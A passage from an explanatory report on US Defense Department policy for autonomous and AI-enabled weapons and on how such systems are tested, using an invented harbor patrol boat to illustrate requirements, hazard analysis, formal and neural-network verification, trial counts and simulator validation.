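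| Manual 5000.101 (2024) | Binding | Operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems |
| Guidebook on AI-enabled systems (February 2025) | Guidance | Developmental testing of systems that contain AI |
| The 2025 guidebook (September 2025) | Guidance | Developmental testing of autonomous systems |
| Chief Digital and AI Office frameworks (2023–2024) | Guidance | Testing AI and using it responsibly |

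A binding document can give a less binding one more force by referring to it. For example, Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's AI ethical principles and its responsible AI strategy, so both have more force for weapons than for other software.

More broadly, the department's AI projects do not all follow its less binding guidance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects about a 2021 memo setting out six tenets of responsible AI. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The GAO's director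 for the review said the memo was "not a department instruction". Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage, but the answers show that guidance alone does not guarantee monitoring.

Lugo and Davis examined the same problem in the software pathway, which the department requires for software-intensive programs. The pathway has a planning phase, in which a program writes its acquisition, test, cybersecurity and support strategies, and an execution phase, in which it builds and releases software in short cycles.

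Lugo and Davis invented two programs, one buying an AI-enabled system and the other conventional software, and traced each step by step through the planning phase. Wherever a program had to write something or make a decision, they recorded whether the official documents gave explicit, partial or no support. The documents consistently supported modular development and general cybersecurity, but gave little or no support for managing training data, tracing a model back to its origins, deciding when to retrain it, or handling drift, the decline in a model's performance as conditions change. Supplementary guidance filled some of these gaps, but Lugo and Davis concluded that program offices still had to rely on inconsistent local interpretation. They recommended creating a separate sub-path for AI and changing the documents that programs already have to produce.

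The study compares texts, so it cannot show how often real programs neglect these tasks. Its list of the main documents, compiled in November 2025, also omits the binding 2024 manual, which covers test data in detail, so the finding is stronger for early planning than for operational testing. Still, programs decide during early planning what data to buy and what records to keep. If the navy does not secure rights to the boat's training photographs in its contract, later testers may be unable to check whether any show fog.

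A later Defense Department instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, requires human review of AI-generated changes to safety-critical code and a record of the models and significant datasets used to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These rules mainly concern AI as a programming tool and do not specify when a program should retrain a model inside a weapon.

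### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. As of early December 2026, it was unconfirmed whether the department had issued the update. A program office should check the department's directives website before relying on the 2023 text.

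Annual review will matter most to slow programs. If the navy started formal development of an armed boat in 2027 and fielded it in 2031, the directive could change several times between the two senior approvals, and a test plan that satisfied officials at the first approval might not satisfy them at the second.

The memorandum also set a deadline of 120 days, or 3 October, for standardized methods of testing, evaluating, verifying and validating national security AI. The director of national intelligence and the secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, were to submit the methods to White House officials before any publication. Some of the methods may be classified, so contractors and outside researchers might see only part of them.

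The White House memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also requires rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. These aims can conflict, and the memorandum does not identify which existing steps are unnecessary. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that he feared the department would change its policy too quickly to think through the consequences. Horowitz was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought it would be useful for Congress to write the role of human judgment into law.

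The Senate Armed Services Committee had already approved such a provision in its draft of the 2027 defense bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress, NOTUS reported. The department can rewrite a directive itself, but not a statute. Congress had not finished the bill by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

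### The dispute over the definition

The order to update the directive revived an argument about what it should cover. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue for a wider definition of "autonomous weapon system." They say officials still apply the term mainly to the drone or munition that delivers the force, while decisions about targets are moving into software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. They would define an autonomous weapon as any agent, whether built into a munition or running as command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Without this change, they argue, the directive's assurance requirements will not apply where the lethal decision is made.

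Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favors an update over a complete rewrite, though he too sees disagreement about what the term means. Horowitz has likewise said the 2023 version was drafted to adapt to new technology.

The existing definition of an autonomous weapon system gives this side a good argument, because it is based on what a system does and never mentions munitions. A weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator selects the targets, and the directive defines an operator as a person. If software chooses a target and a drone strikes it with no person intervening, the software and drone together already fit the definition. CSIS also accepts that the definition is based on function.

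A weapon can miss senior review because of how program offices define their systems. Suppose one office buys the targeting software and another buys the drones. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so the software office could say that its product is exempt. The drone office could say that its drones hit only what they are told to hit. Neither would ask for senior review, even though the combined system selects and engages targets.

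Bondar and Mande propose a broader definition that would include any military agent whose actions can lead to destruction. This would close the gap, but it could also cover logistics or intelligence software several steps removed from a strike. It would also require more testing, because each new type of drone connected to the software might create a new weapon to review. A rule that programs must assess the whole chain from target selection to strike, whoever buys the parts, would address the example more directly without changing the definition.

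### New offices for autonomy

In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a portfolio manager position for unmanned systems that reports directly to senior leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

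The portfolio manager's office recommends how to spend money on autonomy and is designing a purchasing process built around rapid testing and fielding. It can influence testing priorities, but the services will keep most of the funds and continue to run the programs, according to *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The 2023 directive does not give the office a vote in the senior review.

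The command does not yet exist. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for choosing a commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for initial operations. She also reported that a new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. Greenberg Traurig, however, said the president can establish one under existing law and then notify Congress. The firm added that the budget and purchasing powers the Pentagon wants may need legislation. Support in Congress looked tenuous in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

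The department has already shortened approvals for counter-drone systems. A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September calls for legal reviews of these weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Reusing evidence was an aim of the 2015 strategy, and it is sound if the new location resembles the old one. A gun tested against drones over open desert may need further testing before it defends a harbor with ferry traffic. Supervised guns that defend bases against drones can also be exempt from senior review, so these quicker checks matter more for them.

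If Autonomous Warfare Command gains the power to buy its own weapons, the directive will need a further change to give it testing duties. The 2023 version assigns the duty to develop and test autonomous weapons to the service secretaries, the commander of Special Operations Command, and the heads of defense agencies and field activities. It requires other combatant commanders, as users, to employ each weapon in a way consistent with its testing and approval.

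## Writing requirements and checking the design

Once a program office knows which rules apply, it has to write down what the system must do. Testers check the system against this document, so a mistake in it affects all the tests that follow. In theory, good requirements let a company that has never met the buyer build an acceptable system, and let testers decide whether it succeeded. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, such requirements can be written for hardware, power and communications, but often not for autonomous behavior.

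### Why requirements for autonomy are hard to test

The guidebook's example is a robot arm that must avoid objects while grasping a tool. Systems engineers who know little about autonomy tend to make one of two mistakes.

Some requirements writers specify too much. They write that the arm "shall not contact objects" but also require it to grasp the tool, which is an object. To remove the contradiction, they list the objects to avoid, but then the requirements don't prohibit hitting anything missing from the list. Others decide that detailed behavior can't be tested and keep only a general statement such as "the arm shall operate safely", which gives the designer too little to build from and the tester nothing to measure.

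Requirements also leave out things that people would infer. A sailor told to watch a harbor mouth knows not to block the ferry dock, but software needs this in writing, along with the circumstances in which each action is right or wrong. For example, stopping is sensible when a swimmer is ahead but dangerous when a ferry is bearing down from the side.

An office can make its requirements more precise by narrowing the conditions they cover, but the guidebook warns that the result may be inadequate. A patrol boat specified only for calm daylight would be easy to test but useless for watching a harbor at night.

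It is hard to know how common these mistakes are because little information is public. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the field being new and much of the work being proprietary. They surveyed developers about how they specified requirements, but the data are from 2019, and the researchers are now repeating the survey.

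### From a mission to a measurable rule

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends that requirements state what the system must achieve rather than how, ask for the minimum capability needed, and record the conditions they assume. They should also make clear which decisions the system will make. Specifying the method can build in human habits that a machine doesn't need, such as a lookout's turning around to see astern, which is unnecessary on a boat with cameras on every side.

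For the invented patrol boat, engineers might start by dividing the mission into tasks: leave the berth, travel to the harbor mouth, keep watch, report other vessels, keep clear of them, and return. They then assign each decision to the boat or an operator. The boat chooses its own route and speed, but only an operator may send it outside the harbor.

Next they set limits on the operating conditions. Suppose they allow waves of up to two meters, visibility of at least 500 meters, and other vessels moving no faster than 6 meters per second, the harbor's speed limit. If visibility drops below 500 meters, the boat must return to its berth and alert the operator.

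The requirement to "keep clear of other vessels" still needs a minimum distance. The original minimum of 200 meters left the boat unable to pass a ferry in a 300-meter channel, so suppose the navy lowers it to 50 meters. Testers can then record the boat's distance from other vessels and compare it with the minimum.

### Turning the rule into a formula

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how things change over time. If d is the separation in meters between the boat and the nearest other vessel, the rule becomes:

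G (d ≥ 50)

The G stands for "globally" and means "at every moment", so a trial in which the separation falls to 49 meters for one second violates the formula.

Writing the rule this way forces the engineers to settle questions that the English version left open, such as where to measure d. If they measure between the satellite-navigation antennas, which are amidships on both a 12-meter patrol boat and a 60-meter ferry, then when the vessels are lined up end to end, 36 of the 50 meters are hull and only 14 are water. The engineers probably meant the distance between hulls.

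"At every moment" also includes the time the boat spends moored beside other boats, so it would violate the rule before leaving its berth. Even on patrol, no software could guarantee the rule, because a motorboat can always drive up to a patrol boat that has stopped. The engineers might therefore apply the limit only to the boat's own movement:

G ((patrol ∧ moving) → d ≥ 50)

This means that whenever the boat is on patrol and moving, the separation must be at least 50 meters. The requirement has a flaw that is easy to miss, described in the hazard analysis below.

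Both formulas also miss the purpose of the mission. A boat that never leaves its berth satisfies the second one perfectly. The engineers could add a rule that the boat must reach the harbor mouth at least once an hour:

G (F≤60 at_mouth)

Here F≤60 means "at some point in the next 60 minutes". The rule conflicts with the instruction to return to the berth in poor visibility, since a two-hour fog would force the boat to break one rule or the other. If both rules are written in logic, software can search for such conflicts before anyone builds the boat.

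Other needs, such as predictability, are harder to put into a formula. A boat that weaves between ferries at a distance of 51 meters satisfies the separation rule, but captains who can't tell where it will go next may swerve. Finding out what captains consider predictable requires trials with them.

NASA's FRET and the Air Force Research Laboratory's SpeAR let engineers write requirements in restricted English with a precise logical meaning, which was the first goal of the 2015 strategy. Engineers therefore don't have to write the formulas by hand, and a monitor can later use the same formulas to check the boat during operation.

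### Finding hazards when every part works

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, looks for hazards in the way the parts of a system control one another. Many older methods start by asking what happens when a part fails. STPA also covers accidents in which every part does what its designers intended. The Department of Defense guidebook describes four steps, applied here to the boat:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is injury to ferry passengers. The hazard is the boat lying in the path of a vessel that can't avoid it.
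2. Draw the control structure. The operator sends orders to the steering software, which commands the engine and rudder. Radar, cameras and a video link carry information back.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

The third step uses four categories. For the command "stop", they might give:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
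| Not given when needed | The boat keeps going toward a swimmer. |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The boat stops directly in front of a ferry. |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The boat starts braking when it no longer has room to stop. |
| Applied for too long or too short a time | The boat stays stopped while a ferry approaches. |

The last row shows a problem with the revised formula. Suppose the boat stops correctly, 50 meters from an oncoming ferry that can't stop in time. At 6 meters per second, the ferry will cover the gap in about eight seconds. Once the separation is below 50 meters, the rule forbids the boat to move, even to escape, so the ferry hits it although the radar, software and engine have all worked.

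The analysis leads to a new constraint: the boat must be able to move clear of an approaching vessel. The engineers can change the formula to allow this:

G ((patrol ∧ moving) → (d ≥ 50 ∨ away))

Here "away" means that the boat's own motion is taking it farther from the nearest vessel. This permits the escape but doesn't require it, so the engineers would need another rule for when the boat must move.

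The team may find a second cause in the fourth step. Suppose the video reaches the operator four seconds late. The operator sees the ferry, doesn't know that the boat has already started to escape, and orders the boat to stop. No rule that covers only the steering software would prevent this, so the team also has to decide whether the software may override the operator.

The guidebook reports a case study by Bowers and Thomas (2023), in which a team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but had not begun flight tests. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues. For example, some handovers between human and software were ambiguous, and the maneuver meant to return control safely to a human might have been unsafe. The team also made 49 changes to the test procedures.

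This is good evidence that the earlier reviews had missed things. It is weaker evidence that STPA is better than other methods, because a second review of any kind might also have found problems. The results also depend heavily on the analysts' skill, and STPA doesn't directly estimate how likely an accident is.

### Proving that a design meets its requirements

Formal verification is the mathematical kind of verification, and two of its main techniques are model checking and theorem proving.

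Engineers begin model checking by building a simplified model with a finite number of states. A model of the boat might have five operating modes, two radar conditions (working or failed), four distance bands and two conditions for the operator's link. That gives 5 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 80 states, and a computer can easily check all the ways of moving between them.

Suppose the search finds that the radar can fail just after reporting a ferry at 120 meters. The software keeps using the old reading while the ferry comes closer than 50 meters. The model checker prints this sequence step by step, and the engineers then make the software discard any reading more than two seconds old. Tests might have missed the fault unless someone had thought to switch off the radar at the right moment.

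The engineers need to account for the model's simplifications, including how it treats time. If the model checks the separation once a second and two vessels can approach each other at 12 meters per second, the separation could fall from 50 to 44 meters and recover between checks. To guarantee 50 meters at every moment, the engineers would have to require 56 meters at each check.

In theorem proving, engineers use interactive software to construct a mathematical proof. A proof can cover infinitely many values, such as every possible speed. Suppose the boat and another vessel are heading straight toward each other. The boat travels at speed v, starts braking after a delay of τ seconds and slows at a constant rate a. The other vessel keeps going at speed u. The boat covers vτ before braking and v²/(2a) while braking, and takes τ + v/a seconds in all. To stop with 50 meters to spare, it must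 be able to detect the other vessel at a distance of at least:

D = 50 + vτ + v²/(2a) + u(τ + v/a)

If both vessels travel at 6 meters per second, the delay is one second and the boat slows by 0.5 meters per second every second, then D is 50 + 6 + 36 + 78 = 170 meters. The formula holds for other speeds too, so nobody has to test each one. But it applies only until the boat stops. The ferry keeps coming after that, so the boat needs its escape rule.

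### Combining proofs about separate components

When it is too difficult to prove something about the whole boat, engineers can use assume-guarantee reasoning, in which they prove things about each component and combine the proofs using the components' stated assumptions and guarantees. The Department of Defense strategy called for designs to record these "assume/guarantee contracts" formally so that later tests could use them.

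The patrol boat might have these two:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel detector | Visibility of at least 500 meters | It reports every vessel that comes within 250 meters, with a delay of no more than two seconds. |
| Steering software | Reports of every vessel that comes within 170 meters, with a delay of no more than one second | The boat stops at least 50 meters from an oncoming vessel. |

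Each team may have proved its own guarantee correctly, but the two guarantees can't be combined, because the detector can take two seconds and the steering software allows only one. A two-second delay raises D to 182 meters, which is still well within the detector's 250 meters, so the steering team can relax its assumption and redo the proof.

Contracts can also depend on each other. The detector may work only if the boat turns slowly enough to keep its camera images sharp, while the steering software can keep turns slow only if the detector gives it enough warning. Proving each guarantee by assuming the other would be circular. Engineers can avoid this by showing that both guarantees hold at the start, and that if both have held up to any moment, each will hold at the next.

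A correct proof can still fail to protect the boat at sea if the boat doesn't behave as the model assumes. Suppose the engineers measured its braking in calm water, but in two-meter waves it slows only half as quickly. The required detection distance is then 50 + 12 + 72 + 156 = 290 meters, and the detector is guaranteed only to 250.

The Department of Defense guidebook says that formal verification shows a system will behave as intended "under all circumstances defined by the specification". This doesn't cover weed around the propeller unless the specification includes it. The guidebook also cautions that the method needs expensive specialists, can take too much computing for large systems, and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. It advises engineers to document their assumptions carefully, and testers can use those assumptions to decide what to measure. For the boat,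 that includes braking in waves and the detector's delay in rain.

### How large a neural network can current tools verify?

The boat's vessel detector is probably a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on many values, called parameters, set during training. It has no written rules for an engineer to check, so verification tools take a range of inputs and calculate, layer by layer, the range of possible outputs. If every output in that range is acceptable, the calculation proves that the network has the required property for those inputs.

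The calculated range is often too wide. If x is between 2 and 3, simple interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. These errors build up from layer to layer. Better tools track how the values are related, then split difficult cases into smaller ones and try again. The splitting can take a very long time.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 tools on networks ranging from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. The table gives the best tool's result on some of the problem sets. A tool settles a case by proving the property or finding a valid counterexample before time runs out.

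| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small drone's controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Database and video-streaming software | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The best tool proved every property of the database and streaming networks, the largest of which has 37 million parameters, but left a fifth of the cases unsettled for image networks a tenth of that size. The image networks have far more inputs that can vary. The people who set the problems also made the image cases harder by removing those that a basic method could prove.

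It looks feasible to verify a small steering network for the patrol boat if it works from a few numbers, such as distance and bearing. The aircraft networks do a similar job. But most of the competition's problems concern a network's output for a given range of inputs, not what happens as the vehicle moves and each decision changes the next input. So a proof that the network advises a left turn in a certain situation doesn't show that the boat will avoid hitting the ferry.

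A few problem sets do cover a controller and the machine it controls together. The set for the small drone uses a second network to approximate the drone's motion, and the tools checked the stability of the two networks together. In another set of 12 cases, for systems described by two to six numbers, the tools had to determine whether a controlled system that starts in a region marked as safe will stay there. The best tools settled all 12. A similar proof for the boat would depend on an accurate model of how it moves.

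The camera network is much harder to check, and a tool can prove only narrow claims about it. In a typical image problem, the tool checks whether the network gives the right answer for one photograph even if every pixel changes slightly. One network that Ladner and colleagues describe classified 83.5 percent of its test images correctly. When each pixel could change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255, a tool could prove the answer correct for only 66 percent. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, was right on 57 percent of the images and provably right on 35 percent. Fog over a harbor would change the pixels by far more than that, and neither result covers photographs outside the test set.

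Transformers, the newer type of network behind today's language models, are hard to verify, so the competition's image-classification problem uses small ones, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. These classify only about 60 percent of images correctly. Large language models have billions of parameters.

The tools can also be wrong. The organizers recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, including one for the winner. They recorded none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks run with rounded numbers, so a result very close to the limit could change on the boat's own computer. The organizers hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that others can check, but until then a program office that relies on a verified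 network has to trust the tool that verified it.

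## Choosing tests and counting trials

Verification tools can prove only narrow claims about the patrol boat's camera network, so testers also have to run the boat in varied conditions. They can't try every combination. Suppose they choose ten conditions that seem likely to matter: visibility, light, rain, wave height, current, the quality of the radio link, the number of vessels nearby, and the nearest vessel's size, speed and direction. If each has three levels, such as calm, moderate and rough water, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. At ten minutes per encounter, running each combination once would take about 410 days of nonstop testing.

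Repeating one combination would show how much the boat's behavior varies, but according to the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems, it would not adequately characterize the boat across the conditions it may meet. Testers therefore need a plan for choosing combinations, and they need to calculate separately how many trials would support a claim about reliability.

### Covering every pair of levels

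Testers use combinatorial testing to find faults that appear when a few conditions coincide. In its simplest useful form, they make sure that every level of each condition occurs at least once with every level of each other condition. Ten conditions with three levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, so there are 405 combinations to cover. A single run sets all ten conditions and so covers 45 combinations, which means testers need at least nine runs.

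Fifteen runs are enough. To construct them, sort the ten conditions into four groups of two or three. In the first nine runs, all the conditions in a group take the same level:

| Run | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
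| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Any two columns contain all nine pairs of levels, so these runs cover every pair of levels for any two conditions in different groups. Conditions in the same group have so far occurred only at equal levels. Six more runs cover the remaining pairs by giving the conditions in each group different levels, using each of the six possible orders once (1-2-3, 1-3-2 and so on). A group of two uses the first two numbers of each order.

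The fifteen runs miss many combinations of three conditions. There are 120 ways to choose three conditions and 27 combinations of levels for each, or 3,240 in all. Each run covers 120, so fifteen runs cover at most 1,800 and miss at least 44 percent. If the boat's detector fails only when low sun, rain and a small vessel coincide, the testers may never see the failure. They could also miss a fault that occurs only at a value between two of the chosen levels, one that depends on the order of events, or one that depends on a condition nobody listed. Because many pairs of levels occur in only one or two runs, the testers can easily miss an intermittent fault.

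Software engineers also measure "code coverage", the share of a program's code that runs during testing. The boat might run every line of its code on one clear afternoon, so high code coverage does not mean testers have covered the harbor's conditions.

### Measuring what each condition does

A designed experiment also varies several conditions at once, but its purpose is to estimate how much each one matters. The department's regulations require programs to use such statistical methods. Suppose testers measure how close the boat comes to a passing ferry, averaged over several runs (the numbers are illustrative):

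| | Calm water | Waves |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90 meters | 82 meters |
| Fog | 80 meters | 51 meters |

A tester who started from clear, calm conditions and changed one thing at a time would find that waves reduce the average distance by 8 meters and fog reduces it by 10. Subtracting both gives a prediction of 72 meters for fog and waves together. The actual average is 51, so close to the 50-meter minimum that many individual runs probably fall below it. Fog and waves interact, perhaps because the boat detects the ferry late and then takes longer to stop. A tester can find this interaction only with runs that combine the two.

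Testers can save runs by leaving out some combinations, but they lose information. Three conditions at two levels each give eight combinations, and testers can estimate each condition's effect from four carefully chosen ones. However, the third condition's apparent effect then cannot be separated from the interaction of the other two. If the testers see a large effect, they need more runs to find its cause.

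The guidebook therefore recommends testing in sequence, with each round based on the results of the last. This works well when there are many conditions to test, because testers can use a small first round to decide which ones to drop. It works less well if the boat learns between rounds, because a change in the results may then come from the boat rather than the conditions.

### How many trials without a failure?

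To estimate reliability, testers need enough trials rather than varied ones. Let R be the boat's reliability, the probability that it completes a randomly chosen encounter without breaking its separation rule. If the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is Rⁿ.

The testers want to avoid passing a boat that is less reliable than they claim. If they want 95 percent confidence, a boat with a reliability of exactly R should have at most a 5 percent chance of getting through all n trials. Writing C for the confidence, this means Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives:

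n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Testers have to round the formula's result up to a whole number. For R = 0.99 and C = 0.95, the result is 298.1, so they need 299 trials without a failure.

| Reliability to demonstrate | Trials without failure (95% confidence) | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 5 hours |
| 99% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 21 days |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 208 days |

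For high reliabilities, the number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so each extra nine of reliability requires about ten times as many trials. 99 percent is not a high standard for a harbor, because a boat with 40 encounters a day would still break the rule about every two and a half days.

The same arithmetic applies to hours. In the earlier example, the boat has one collision in 50,000 hours of patrol. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no worse than that, testers would need about 150,000 hours without a collision, or 17 years with one boat.

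Allowing one failure raises the number of trials needed to demonstrate 99 percent reliability from 299 to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628. Testers should choose the plan in advance. Suppose they plan 299 trials with no failures allowed, have one failure, and extend the test to 473. A boat that is exactly 99 percent reliable then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent.

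A plan that allows no failures also rejects many good boats. A boat that is 99.9 percent reliable fails a tenth as often as the target allows, but has about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. A program manager might reasonably ask to repeat the test, but repeated attempts weaken the evidence. A boat that is exactly 99 percent reliable has about a 22 percent chance of passing at least one of five such tests.

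### What the count assumes

The formula holds only if the trials are independent, the test conditions represent those in service, and the software stays the same. Autonomy makes each of these requirements harder to meet.

Suppose testers run 30 encounters a day for ten days. Encounters on the same day share weather and traffic, so their results tend to agree. Statisticians approximate the equivalent number of independent trials by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per day and ρ is the correlation between results on the same day. With a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so the 300 trials count as about 77 independent ones. If none fails, they support a claim of about 96 percent reliability instead of 99. Simulated trials can be even less independent. If the software and simulator are both deterministic, 299 runs from an identical starting point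 amount to one trial. A boat that adapts after a near miss also carries the effects of one encounter into the next.

Representative conditions matter because R is an average over the mix of encounters the testers chose. If 2 percent of encounters in service involve kayaks in fog and the tests include none, the boat could pass every test and still fail in all of those encounters.

Testers can't treat the pass rate from a designed experiment as the boat's reliability, because such experiments include difficult conditions more often than the boat would meet them in service. Suppose half the runs are in fog, and the boat succeeds 99.8 percent of the time in clear weather and 96 percent in fog. The pass rate in the experiment is 97.9 percent. If the harbor has fog only 5 percent of the time, the boat's reliability there is about 99.6 percent. Testers can correct the average if they know how often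 each condition occurs, but they probably don't know that for a wartime harbor.

The count also applies to only one version of the software. Developers normally fix the faults that testers find, so successes recorded before a fix came from a boat running different software. Some of that evidence may still be useful, but the formula doesn't show how much.

### Getting more trials

Most programs can't afford thousands of live encounters, so they replace some of the real people, machines and surroundings with cheaper substitutes. The department calls this mix of real and substitute elements "live, virtual and constructive" testing.

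| Kind of test | Patrol boat example |
|---|---|
| Constructive | Software plays the boat, the ferries and the operator. |
| Virtual | A real operator supervises a simulated boat. |
| Live | The real boat meets real vessels. |
| Mixed | The real boat crosses an empty bay while a computer adds simulated ferries to its sensor data. |
| Surrogate platform | The boat's software steers a cheaper, well-understood motorboat. |

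Constructive simulation provides the most trials. If a simulator runs ten times faster than real time and the navy runs 1,000 copies, a million ten-minute encounters take about 17 hours, compared with 19 years for one copy in real time. But according to the Department of Defense guidebook, some autonomy software works properly only at normal speed, in which case the 1,000 copies would take a week.

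Mixed tests keep the real hull, engine and water but remove the danger of hitting a ferry. Surrogates let engineers learn about the software before risking an expensive vehicle. For aircraft, the guidebook suggests starting with simulated physics, then moving to a small drone, a modified fighter and finally the intended aircraft. Even a foam hobby plane can supply the position and motion data the software needs. But a surrogate may turn or stop differently from the final vehicle, so a good result shows only that the software can control the surrogate.

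Testers get the most from these methods by alternating between them. They run a large batch of simulations to find the conditions where the boat nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, then run the expensive live trials in the conditions in between. If a live result differs from the simulation, the cause is usually a wrong assumption in the simulator. Testers correct it, rerun the batch and use the new results to choose the next live trials.

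### Checking the simulator

Before anyone relies on these results, the program has to verify, validate and accredit the simulator. Instruction 5000.61 sets the department's policy for this.

Engineers could verify the patrol boat's simulator by checking it against a case they can solve by hand. The earlier calculation gave a braking distance of 36 meters in calm water. If the simulated boat stops in 30 meters, the code probably has an error.

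Validating the simulation requires comparing its results with the real boat's. The guidebook recommends comparing the spread of the results as well as the average. Suppose simulated stopping distances average 36 meters with a standard deviation of 2, while live distances average 37 meters with a standard deviation of 8. The averages are close, but if the distances follow a normal distribution, the simulated boat almost never needs more than 50 meters to stop, while the real one does about 5 percent of the time.

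An official can then accredit the simulator for a stated purpose, such as estimating separation in daylight with waves up to one meter high. The guidebook favors simulators that the government owns and runs independently of the developer. It also recommends using the system's actual software in the simulation, which may not be possible unless the program's contract secures access to that software.

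To find out whether simulated results carry over, testers can record the simulator's predictions, run the same encounters live and compare them. Several patterns should worry them:

- Live failures in encounters that the simulator rated as easy.
- Errors that all point in one direction, such as the real boat always stopping late.
- Agreement only in the conditions that engineers used to tune the simulator.
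- Results that change sharply with a small change in an uncertain setting, such as the amount of noise in the camera images.

Even perfect agreement between simulation and live tests may be weak evidence about rare failures. If the simulator predicts one failure in 1,000 encounters and testers run 20 live encounters without a failure, the results match. But a boat that failed 13 percent of the time would have about a 6 percent chance of passing all 20. The few live trials limit what testers can conclude about the real boat, even if a million simulated encounters give a precise estimate of how the simulated one behaves.

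Bayesian statistics can combine evidence from simulations and live tests. Analysts start with a degree of belief about the boat's reliability and update it as live results arrive. If they first treat every reliability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, they need 298 live successes without a failure to be 95 percent sure that the boat is at least 99 percent reliable. If they decide that the simulations are worth 100 live successes, they need only 198 more. The figure of 100 is a judgment, and managers on a tight schedule have a reason to choose a larger one.

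### Searching for the edge of failure

Random trials mostly produce ordinary encounters. To find failures faster, testers can use a search program that runs a simulation and chooses the next case based on the result. The Department of Defense guidebook describes tools that look for boundaries, where a small change in conditions causes a large change in performance.

The patrol boat's stopping formula gives a simple example. In calm water, with a two-second delay and a detection range of 250 meters, the boat can stop 50 meters short of an oncoming vessel only if the vessel is moving slower than 10.9 meters per second. A search program could find this boundary without the formula by starting with speeds between 0 and 20, then repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the change from success to failure. Ten tests would locate the boundary to within 0.02 meters per second.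 When waves halve the boat's braking, the boundary falls to about 4.5 meters per second, below the harbor's speed limit of 6.

With ten conditions, the boundary is a complicated surface and the search is much harder. A search program may miss small, isolated regions where the boat fails. Testers can also deliberately make parts of the system fail, for example by cutting the radio link or feeding the boat invalid data, to see whether it recovers safely.

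The cases that a search finds do not belong in the reliability calculation, because twenty failures among them might represent half of all encounters or one in ten million. Engineers can use these cases to find problems to fix, and testers can use them to decide where live trials would be most informative. If the simulator puts the boundary at 4.5 meters per second, a few live encounters at 4 and 5 would check that much better than many at 1.

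### From simulation to flight with the X-62A

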